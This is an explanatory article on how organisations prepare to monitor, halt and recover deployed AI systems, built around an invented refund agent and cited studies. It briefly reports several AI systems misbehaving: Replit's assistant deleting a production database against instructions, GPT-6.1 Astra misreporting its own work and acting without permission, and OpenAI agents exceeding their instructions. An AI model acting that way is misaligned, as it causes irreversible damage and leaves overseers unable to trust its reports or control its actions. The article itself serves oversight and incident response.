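# Operational readiness of deployed AI systems: shutdown authority, failure detection and incident response

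## What operational readiness means and why a good model is not enough

Operational readiness is an organisation's tested ability to run a system, notice its failures, stop it and recover. For an AI system, this covers the model and the staff, procedures, monitoring and controls around it. The system may be a model that screens loan applications, a chatbot that answers customers, or an agent, which is a language model that takes actions by calling software tools. Model readiness is narrower and covers only how well the model scores in tests before release. A company whose model passes every test may still have nobody who would notice if it were paying out money wrongly overnight.

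The organisation that builds an AI model or system (the developer) is often not the one responsible for running it (the deployer), and the deployer often has no access to the model's internals. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer. A shop that rents a model from that company is only a deployer, but it is responsible for most of the work of noticing and stopping failures.

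### The refund agent and the basic terms

The refund agent, an invented example, is an AI agent that handles 600 refund requests an hour for an online retailer. It normally pays 1% of them wrongly, at $50 each. One day a fault raises the error rate to 10%. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks its operating limits. If someone catches the problem before any harm, it is a near miss.

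The retailer has on-call staff, who are assigned to answer alerts at a given hour. Once they know of the fault, they may want a halt, which means stopping all or part of the running system by any means. A mechanism that halts a system quickly is popularly called a "kill switch". Having one does not settle who may use it. Shutdown authority is the recognised right to order a halt, and the people who have it can easily be different from those with the technical ability. For example, the engineer on duty may have the password but not the right to use it, while the finance director may have the right but not know where the switch is.

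A halted agent is in a safe state only if it does no further harm, so payments already in the queue have to stop too. Customers still want their refunds, so a fallback (staff, fixed rules or an older model) does the work in the meantime. Engineers may then attempt a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model, prompt, code or configuration. Afterwards they write a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the repairs to be made.

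Rollback helps most when a new release caused the fault. Many companies guard against bad releases with a canary release, in which a new version first gets a small share of traffic and engineers compare it with the old one. Faults can also occur without a release. For example, a model can perform worse because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs.

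### Readiness reviews before AI

Nuclear engineering and spaceflight had formal readiness reviews well before AI agents existed. The US Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (Order 425.1D, 2010) set out when the department's nuclear facilities needed a review before starting work, or before resuming it after anything more than a short routine interruption. Managers had to get the facility ready before the review, rather than use the review to get it ready, and the contractor had to certify in writing that it was ready. The department's own team then checked the claim, and its senior members could not normally come from the offices directly responsible for the work. If a department official had ordered a shutdown for safety reasons, an official of comparable rank had to approve the restart.

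The department has since revised the order twice. The version now in force, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), applies to fewer facilities, but the review still covers personnel, procedures, programs and equipment. Reviewers check that there are enough qualified people, that emergency drills are on record, and that staff can show what they know in interviews and live demonstrations. NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, include a similar Operational Readiness Review of hardware, software, personnel and procedures. Before the review begins, a project must have finished its contingency plans, trained its operators in them and updated its list of single points of failure.

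Google adapted the idea to internet services. Its site reliability engineers, the staff who keep services running, conduct a Production Readiness Review before they accept responsibility for a service. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* lists monitoring, emergency response, capacity planning and the handling of changes among the areas the review covers. For example, reviewers may ask whether an update affects an unreasonably large part of the system at once. Unlike reviewers in the nuclear model, Google's also help repair the service they are judging, which makes them more useful to its developers but less independent. The process is also slow, and taking on one service typically occupied two or three engineers for two or three quarters.

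*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning models are quick to build but expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is the later work created by shortcuts that engineers take to move fast. In a mature system, the paper says, the learning code might be 5% of the whole or less, and the rest moves data in and out. That data often comes from other teams, who may change it at any time. Even correcting a badly calibrated input can make a model less accurate if the model has learned to compensate for the error. The paper draws on engineers' experience at one company and reports no measurements, but its main recommendation, live monitoring combined with an automated response, is still the core of operational readiness.

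### How much depends on the model

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tried to separate the effect of an agent's model from that of its operating context. It tested agents built on three models of increasing strength over 10,000 turns in healthcare and finance. Half the turns used a poor context, with weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and half used a fuller one. The strongest model failed on 49% of turns in the poor context, while the middle model failed on only 0.5% in the fuller context. The fuller context did not make up for the weakest model, which still failed on 52% of turns.

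These rates come from traps designed to provoke failure, so they do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose test software scored the agents. The middle and strongest models performed almost identically overall, at 25.2% and 24.9%, so the results do not show how a much stronger model would have performed. The experiment varied instructions, tools and controls, but it did not test whether anyone would have noticed and halted a failing agent in live use. It supports the more limited point that one can infer little about the system around a model from the model's strength.

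The receiving organisation can also be the obstacle. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, as a screening aid. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but needed more than six further months to extend data collection to other schools because each step required approvals and access. The other looks for signs of learning risk in recordings of children reading aloud. Before any broad use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores and a route for referring flagged children to qualified staff. Neither system had gone beyond a limited pilot when the paper appeared. The paper covers only two cases, both held back before wide release, so it cannot show what happens when an unready institution goes ahead anyway.

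Delaying a system's launch for more testing does not remove the need for readiness either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which offers organisations a launch checklist, begins its case for human oversight by observing that even well-tested agents fail in production under conditions nobody anticipated during development.

### Why ordinary software operations are not enough

Operations teams use tools that detect when software crashes, returns an error code or slows down. An AI system can fail while still answering normally. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the agent leaves its task incomplete but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no delay. The faulty refund agent would look healthy on these tools because it answers every request promptly, even though it pays the wrong people.

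Machine learning systems can fail without raising an error, as the textbook chapter *ML Operations* points out. The chapter contrasts them with traditional software, which it says fails visibly, but cloud systems also degrade while their health checks report no problem. Language models can fail in a worse way, by turning an internal error into fluent, false output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour. Wu documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 automated tests. In one of them, a logging bug fed an error page to the model, which wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent industry crisis and sent it to the user. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of them.

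Wu ran the system and selected only failures that had been silent, so the study cannot show how common such failures are. It also omits failures that nobody had yet found, so it probably understates how long failures stay silent. Only four of the 22 involved a model inventing content. The rest were mostly ordinary software faults, such as suppressed errors, skipped deployment steps and wrong assumptions about where files were stored, so an AI system needs all the care that other software needs, as well as some of its own.

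Variable output is another difficulty. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that results differed between runs, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. They measure consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20% scores 1, while an agent that succeeds four times in five on every task has the same 80% accuracy but scores 0.36. An operator can route the first agent's bad tasks to a person but can't do this for the second, and engineers who rerun one of its failed cases may see it succeed.

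Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, and the newest models tested date from mid-2026. One benchmark was cut to 26 customer-service tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. Violations became rarer in recent models. The most common violation in the customer-service tests was an incorrect charge or refund, so the refund agent's fault is plausible.

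Operators often find out late whether a system's output was correct. A lender learns whether a loan was sound months after approving it, and a retailer may learn of a wrong refund only when accountants reconcile the books. Many published methods for detecting agent failures assume labelled data, meaning runs that someone has already marked as right or wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that a monitor in live use typically has no such labels and must rely on what the system records, such as transcripts and tool call results.

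Finally, the deployer may not control the model. Sculley and colleagues' warning about inputs owned by other teams now applies to the model itself. A retailer that rents a model can change its own prompt, tools and permissions, but it cannot retrain the model or roll back to a version that the developer has withdrawn. It can still cut the agent off from the payment system, so a deployer should be able to halt an agent without the developer's help.

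### What a slow response costs

The cost of an incident depends heavily on how long it lasts. Time to detect runs from the start of the fault until someone, or an automatic monitor, notices it. Time to decide runs from then until the order to halt, and time to halt from the order until the harmful activity ends. In the simplest case:

**extra loss = extra loss per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)**

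The refund agent normally loses $300 an hour (600 × 1% × $50). The fault raises this to $3,000, so the extra loss is $2,700 an hour. Suppose the retailer takes 8 hours to detect the fault, 2 hours to decide and half an hour to halt the agent. The table shows how much the retailer would save by shortening one interval at a time.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Halt | Extra loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
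| As it happened | 8 h | 2 h | 0.5 h | $28,350 | – |
| Detection in one hour | 1 h | 2 h | 0.5 h | $9,450 | $18,900 |
| Immediate decision | 8 h | 0 h | 0.5 h | $22,950 | $5,400 |
| Instant halt | 8 h | 2 h | 0 h | $27,000 | $1,350 |

An hour saved at any stage is worth $2,700 to the retailer. Detection matters most in this example because it takes up most of the hours, and a perfect kill switch would recover less than 5% of the loss. The figures are invented, but long detection times do occur in practice. In Wu's longest case, the failure went undetected for 60 days, which would cost about $3.9 million at the same hourly rate.

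When losses accumulate faster, the time it takes to halt the system matters more. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. At that rate, more than $10 million a minute, the half-hour halt that was a minor item for the retailer would alone cost $310 million. Any procedure that requires a meeting first would be too slow.

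The formula leaves out irreversible harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Such damage happens in a moment, so detecting it quickly does little to help. Limited permissions and backups have to be in place beforehand.

It also assumes a constant rate of loss. If customers told one another about the easy refunds and the extra loss doubled every four hours, the same ten and a half hours would cost about $80,500. About $8,000 of that would be lost in the last half hour, so a quick halt would be worth about six times as much as in the table.

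The errors also have to be corrected after the agent stops. By then, it has handled 6,300 requests since the fault began and paid about 630 of them wrongly, 567 more than usual. Nobody knows which ones, so staff may have to check all 6,300. At five minutes each, that would take 525 hours, and every further hour the fault goes undetected would add another 50 hours of checking.

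## Deciding whether a system may go live

An organisation can use a readiness review to decide whether an AI system may go live. Nuclear and spaceflight reviews are large and formal, but companies that change their software every week need a lighter process.

### A readiness review step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, described its own review process in a customer guide, *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022). Each engineering team reviews its own service with a checklist that AWS builds from past incidents. AWS did not design the process for AI in particular, but most of it would suit the refund agent.

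Someone has to convene the review, preferably long before launch. AWS's *Gaining adoption*, a chapter of the guide, says that teams begin the review when they propose a new service, a new feature or a change of architecture. They answer questions about design first and testing later, then finish with a plan for the remaining risks. For a company's first review, AWS's *OPS07-BP02 Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness* recommends gathering people from security, operations and development, asking each for at least one requirement, and keeping the list to thirty items or fewer. The retailer's head of operations might convene the review of the refund agent. The review would also need someone from finance, because the agent spends money, and someone from customer service, whose staff will do the work if the agent stops.

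The reviewers then ask for evidence. The sample questions in AWS's *Appendix B* include whether faulty releases roll back automatically, whether someone other than the author approves every change, and whether the team has held a "game day", a rehearsed failure that tests the alarms and the on-call engineers. For the refund agent, reviewers would also want its error rate on past requests, the largest payment it can make without approval, and the name of the person who receives alerts overnight.

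Someone must also be able to refuse a launch. According to *The ORR tool*, AWS keeps its checklist short by including only risks serious enough to prevent a launch. OpenAI has a more formal process for the most severe risks from its models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers therefore cannot block a launch by themselves, and the people who can block one also have commercial reasons to go ahead. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale if the manager who promised the refund agent by Christmas also approves its launch.

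Approval often comes with conditions. AWS teams record the remaining risks and add unfinished repairs to their regular work list. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers could initially use GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, for advanced cybersecurity work. The retailer might approve the refund agent to handle a small share of requests, with payments of up to $100. Each condition needs an owner and an end date, or a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

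The last step is to agree what will trigger a new review. AWS expects one at least once a year, and also when there are new features or changes to the architecture. For an AI system, the list should include a new model version, tool, user group or permission. Some of these changes take minutes to make and look too small to review. In the example incident in AWS's *Appendix A*, someone had given a service extra permissions to read a database, and the company had approved the change. If the retailer opens its refund agent to business customers, the error rate might stay at 1%, but if their average refund is $2,000 instead of $50, each mistake costs forty times as much.

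### The ML Test Score

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, tried to turn readiness into a number. They worked at Google and drew on its experience with systems such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. Their 28 tests fall into four groups of seven:

- **Data:** for example, engineers have written down what normal inputs look like, so that software can reject an adult who is twelve feet tall.
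- **Model:** for example, the model is accurate enough for every important group of cases, such as each country, and not only on average.
- **Infrastructure:** for example, engineers can quickly return to an earlier version of the model.
- **Monitoring:** for example, the team finds out when another system that it depends on changes.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the results, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. Each of the four groups of tests has a maximum of 7 points, and the final score is the lowest group total.

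Suppose the refund agent scores 6 for data, 5 for the model, 5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its average is 4.1, which Breck and colleagues would consider appropriate for a mission-critical system. Its actual score is the minimum, 0.5, which they associate with possible "serious holes in reliability". The minimum is more informative here because, without monitoring, the agent could pay out money wrongly all night, however carefully the team had checked its data. Using the minimum also gives the team a reason to work on monitoring next, since two automated monitoring tests would raise the score to 2.5, or "reasonably tested", while another automated data test would leave it at 0.5.

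Breck and colleagues acknowledge that much of an individual engineer's work will not show up in the score. They also write that adding any test will raise the score, but under their own rule this is true only of tests in the weakest group. A more serious problem is that strengths can still hide weaknesses within a group. A system that passed every automated test except the one for rollback would score 6, in the highest band, although nobody could quickly return it to an earlier version.

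"The ML Test Score" reports interviews with 36 Google teams and found that none of its readiness tests was in use at more than 80% of them. It suggests that the most important test might be the one that compares a model's inputs in live use with its training inputs. Mismatches had caused problems for many teams, yet few had implemented the test. Several teams also relied on a larger team to notice faults in their data or service, although a small system's errors can go unnoticed amid the normal variation in a large one.

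The score bands matched other impressions of Google's systems, but the paper does not report whether systems with higher scores had fewer incidents. The tests also assume that a company trains its own model. A retailer that rents a model cannot, for example, check whether the training is reproducible. None of the 28 tests covers who may order a halt.

### Self-assessment and outside assurance

AWS lets teams assess themselves because it has many independent teams and does not want reviews to slow them down. The weakness is that a team that wants to launch is judging its own work. AWS partly compensates with "Ops Champions", experienced engineers who challenge a team's answers and attend its review meeting, as AWS's *Iteration* describes. The checklist questions come from real incidents, near misses and failures that engineers fear. This keeps them practical, but a company launching its first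 AI agent has no incidents of its own and will have to draw on other companies' published accounts.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for assessors from outside the team. The assessor identifies and interviews the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, as well as the people it affects. The interviews cover every stage from the original reason for the project to live monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then grades each topic on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for the result. The whole system then receives one of four overall grades. One grade is for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to judge, so a company cannot get a good report by withholding evidence.

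Two of the researchers tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the project with little evidence that it was technically feasible, and its designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One user wanted to know how the tool affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out.

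These trials are weak evidence that outside assurance would stop an unsafe launch. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, and the researchers graded it with a scheme they had designed using their interviews about it. They did not collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so they mainly tested the interviews. They also showed the process to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom found it sound after a ten-minute presentation. Some wanted changes for companies that use another company's model, as most deployers do. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to the process.

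At least one large developer has since agreed to outside assessment. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on its premises to evaluate its safeguards, monitoring and models' alignment, meaning how well the models do what people intend. OpenAI was under much more public scrutiny than an ordinary retailer, so this does not show that most deployers would volunteer.

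A company can also combine the two approaches. Self-assessment is quick enough to repeat for every new feature, while Kim and colleagues needed an hour or two just for each interview. The retailer might review small changes itself and bring in an outside reviewer before letting the agent make much larger payments.

### Shadow running, canary releases and staged expansion

Tests before launch use past or invented requests, which may differ from live ones. In shadow running, a new system receives copies of real requests but nobody acts on its answers, so its mistakes can't harm customers. The refund agent would record which refunds it would have paid, and engineers would compare these with the decisions staff made. However, if the agent asked for a photograph of the damaged goods, the customer would never see the request, and the rest of the conversation would go untested. Engineers would also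 have to stop the agent from making real payments, so the payment step would go untested too.

A canary release also tests these parts, but it exposes some customers to mistakes. Breck and colleagues recommend increasing the new model's share of traffic gradually, as engineers see it behave normally. This can also reveal faults unrelated to the model's accuracy, such as servers whose older code cannot load the model. Many of the Google teams used canary releases, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that they would never do it again.

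The length of a canary release depends on how small a deterioration the retailer wants to catch. Suppose a new version of the refund agent gets 5% of traffic, or 30 requests an hour, and staff check an equal number of cases from the old version. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). If *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one, a standard approximation for the cases needed from each version is:

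**cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests. For a rise from 1% to 10%, it gives about 100. The table shows how long the new version takes to handle that many requests.

| Share of traffic | Requests an hour | Rise from 1% to 2% | Rise from 1% to 10% |
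|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 77 h | 3.2 h |
| 20% | 120 | 19 h | 0.8 h |
| 50% | 300 | 7.7 h | 0.3 h |

Sending a larger share of traffic to the new version gives a faster answer, and the loss up to that point is about the same because the answer requires the same number of cases. For the rise to 10%, the loss is about $440 in extra wrong refunds at any share. A small share limits the further loss if the answer is delayed. If the people checking the refunds take another eight hours to report, the fault costs a further $1,080 at 5% of traffic, compared with $21,600 at full traffic.

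Delays of this kind are likely, because the times in the table assume that the retailer knows at once whether each refund was right. If it has to wait for its accountants to find out, a three-hour canary release may not reveal a fault for weeks. Staff can check the cases by hand instead, but at five minutes a case, checking those from both versions would take about 16 hours of work for the large fault and about 385 hours for the small one.

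The formula is also an approximation, and a rough one when errors are few. The old version would make only about one error in 100 cases, so a careful team would check more than 100. With 80% power, the retailer will still miss a real doubling of errors one time in five. Engineers who look at the results every hour and stop at the first significant difference will get false alarms more often than the 5% they planned for, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks.

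Rare but severe mistakes are even harder to find this way. If 2,300 cases contain no such mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident only that they happen less than about once in 770 requests. At full traffic, that could still mean one every 77 minutes. The retailer therefore has to control this risk by limiting what the agent can do.

Staged expansion applies the same idea over a longer period, and the stages can differ in users or permissions as well as traffic. The refund agent might start with small refunds that staff approve, then pay small refunds without approval, and only later handle large ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days may reveal common faults but not ones that develop slowly. If managers fix the dates in advance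 and no result could change them, the stages still limit early harm, but managers are not using the results to decide whether to expand.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal), reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services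 even when this might be unsafe.

A release test can require a fixed standard, an improvement on the previous version, or both. Breck and colleagues suggest, for example, that errors in a group of cases should stay below 5% and rise by less than 1% from the last release. GPT-6.1 Astra met neither kind of standard, since Jain also said that it was not reliable enough to release safely. The comparison with its predecessor was demanding, because OpenAI had described that model in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* as better than the one before it at staying within its authorised scope.

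The decision, which Zeff called a rare case, is evidence that a developer will sometimes refuse to launch a more capable model because of how it behaves. It is harder to know how much the review process contributed, because Beaumont's report includes no test scores and OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. With less pressure, the same test results might not have stopped a release.

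Even if a company refuses a public launch, it needs to review internal use separately, because an agent that never reaches a customer can still do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

On the day it confirmed the refusal, OpenAI also proposed a much earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as a goal it was working towards, and acknowledged that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to match the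 rigour of those industries.

### Paperwork and exercises

Any of these reviews can become a formality. A team with a launch date has a reason to tick every box, and a reviewer who sees only the form cannot tell whether a procedure works. Kim and colleagues worry that their own framework could be used by organisations for "performative compliance". They suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would help, since a company might then fear for its reputation.

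The interviews at Google provide some evidence on both sides. The questions uncovered real gaps. One team found a thousand-line file of untested code that produced all its model's inputs, and another realised that it would not notice if its predictions became poor in a single country. A third team, which worked with speech, confidently answered that its system could not be biased because it handled only sound waves. That answer would probably have passed on a written form, but the interviewers asked whether the team had checked that the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had missed something.

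It is less clear whether reviews reduce incidents. AWS says its reviews have helped make incidents shorter, fewer and smaller, but it is describing its own programme. Kim and colleagues say a true test of their framework would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time, which they have not yet attempted.

One reply to the paperwork objection is that the evidence should come from exercises. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rollback in normal conditions because it is an emergency procedure. AWS asks teams how quickly they could restart a service after a shutdown and whether they have practised doing so. At the retailer, the on-call engineer could restore the previous version on a test copy of the refund agent while a reviewer timed it. Engineers could also send the copy a batch of requests that it will pay wrongly, without warning the person on duty, then time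 the alert and see whether anyone responds. Drills for halting the live agent follow the same principle.

Exercises take staff time and cover only the failures that someone thought of. They can also become a formality, because a team may answer "yes" based on a rehearsal two years ago by engineers who have since left. The reviewers should therefore ask when the exercise took place, who took part, what times they achieved and what went wrong. If the model, the tools or most of the on-call staff have changed since then, the team should repeat the exercise before launch.

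## Detecting failure in systems that predict or classify

Most faults begin after the readiness review, so someone has to watch the system once it is live. If a system predicts or classifies, its answers can usually be checked against what happens later, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient falls ill. These results often come too late to limit the damage, so operators also watch signals that are less direct but arrive sooner. The refund agent's choice to pay or refuse is a classification, so these signals apply to that choice, but the agent's conversations and other actions need further checks.

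| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health (errors, response time) | Seconds to minutes | Crashes and overload | Wrong answers given on time |
| Input checks | Seconds to minutes | Missing or impossible data | Plausible but false data |
| Drift | Hours to weeks | Cases unlike earlier ones | Whether answers are worse |
| Changes in outputs | Hours to weeks | More approvals or alerts than usual | Errors that cancel out |
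| Human overrides | Hours to weeks | Disagreement from people who know the case | Errors in cases nobody reviews |
| Measured accuracy | Days to years | The actual error rate | Recent errors, and cases with no known outcome |

### Service health and input checks

On 18 November 2025, a bad file caused both a loud failure and a quiet one at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its software uses a machine learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the bad file to a change in database permissions, which had filled the model's list of inputs with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software could handle no more than 200.

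The oversized list crashed the newer version of the software, and visitors saw error pages. An automated test detected this about three minutes after the first customer errors. The older version produced no errors, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. Counting error pages would not have revealed this failure.

Engineers could not identify the cause even from the loud alarm. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and the team at first suspected an attack. Engineers stopped the bad files almost three hours after the first alert. Checking the file before distribution could have prevented both failures, and Cloudflare now plans to vet its own configuration files as strictly as data from users.

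Input checks work best when engineers can say in advance what is impossible. A retailer can reject a $500 refund on a $50 order, but a forged receipt for the right amount would pass the check.

### Drift with and without harm

Each input may be valid while the overall mix changes. A common measure of this is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide an input into ranges, or bins, and compare each bin's share of recent cases (actual) with its share in a reference period (expected):

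**PSI = sum over bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of refund requests are normally for less than $25, 30% are for $25 to $75, and 20% are for more. The shares then change to 40%, 30% and 30%. The first bin contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or 0.022, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. This is below the customary alert level of 0.1, although the share of large requests has grown by half. An alert would require about 13% of all requests to move from the lowest bin to the highest, instead of 10%.

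The 0.1 level is a convention about the size of a change and doesn't account for random variation. Random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. For 600 requests that average is about 0.003, so a reading of 0.063 over an hour almost certainly reflects a real change. For a small canary release with 30 requests an hour, the average is about 0.067, so the same reading would not be evidence of a change.

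A real change in the data may not harm a model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift test detected the pandemic's effect on the data after some delay, but the performance of the model reading the X-rays stayed roughly stable. The test also needed a lot of data. When they artificially raised the proportion of men, the test detected no change in samples of 500 images, and in samples of 4,000 it detected the change only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could take months to produce that many X-rays.

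In a stricter test, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*) altered the internal data of two X-ray models in ways that the final layer ignores, so the answers could not change. A monitor on the internal data raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The researchers then altered the images, for example by blurring them. Output signals better predicted errors in the models' stated probabilities, but a signal from the internal data best predicted when the models became worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of harm matters. Both models fell short of the study's own minimum standard on these images, so the results concern the monitors and not the models' safety in a clinic.

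Harm can also occur without visible drift. If a software bug makes the refund agent ignore the return deadline, its error rate could rise from 1% to 10% while the requests, and therefore the PSI, stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 and none of the drift monitors gave a reliable signal.

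The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its inputs drifted and its performance fell, but the drift may not have caused the decline. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the algorithm to records from 2016 to 2021, covering more than five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by 18,288. Many inputs had shifted during the pandemic, but precision fell just as much when the researchers retrained the algorithm without those inputs.

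A likelier cause is that admissions and deaths fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. The algorithm still placed about 48% of these cases in the high-risk group, much as before, so its ranking of patients had hardly deteriorated. But the group always contains a tenth of all patients, so a smaller share of it were true cases, and staff who treated everyone in it as high-risk would have been wrong more often.

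### Outputs and overrides

Outputs are available immediately and are closer to the harm than inputs are. Suppose the refund agent normally approves 480 of its 600 requests an hour, and the fault makes it approve 54 more (9% of all requests) that it should refuse. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 20, so counting approvals each hour could expose the fault within an hour instead of eight. However, the count would not change if the agent also refused 54 valid requests that it would normally approve.

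Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplies hospitals with a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan had already paused its alerts after nurses reported too many of them.

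The count showed a heavier workload, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the increase in alerts may have been justified.

Human disagreement is another signal, and the nurses' complaints were an informal version of it. A retailer can record it more systematically by counting how often staff reverse the agent's decisions. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but a low rate is only reassuring if staff examine the cases. Customer complaints are also one-sided, since customers who are wrongly refused a refund will object, but few will report receiving one by mistake.

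### Late and missing outcomes

Measured accuracy is the most direct evidence of whether a system is failing, and bank regulators expect it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of sound practice, including for models bought from a vendor. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI.

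A monitor that relies on correct answers detects failure late when those answers arrive late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that received the correct answers without delay raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. When the answers arrived a week late, the alarm was also a week late. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, the simulation ended before the monitor raised any alarm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of such methods, concludes that they suit periodic audits better than live monitoring.

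Operators never observe some of the outcomes their systems predict. A lender, for example, can count the approved loans that default, but it cannot count the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of those deteriorations. The records then show only ten, so the model's precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon a good model for this reason. Withholding predictions for randomly chosen patients gives an accurate measure but may put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the model. This worked in their simulations, but it requires an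 accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether hidden differences between treated and untreated patients have distorted that estimate.

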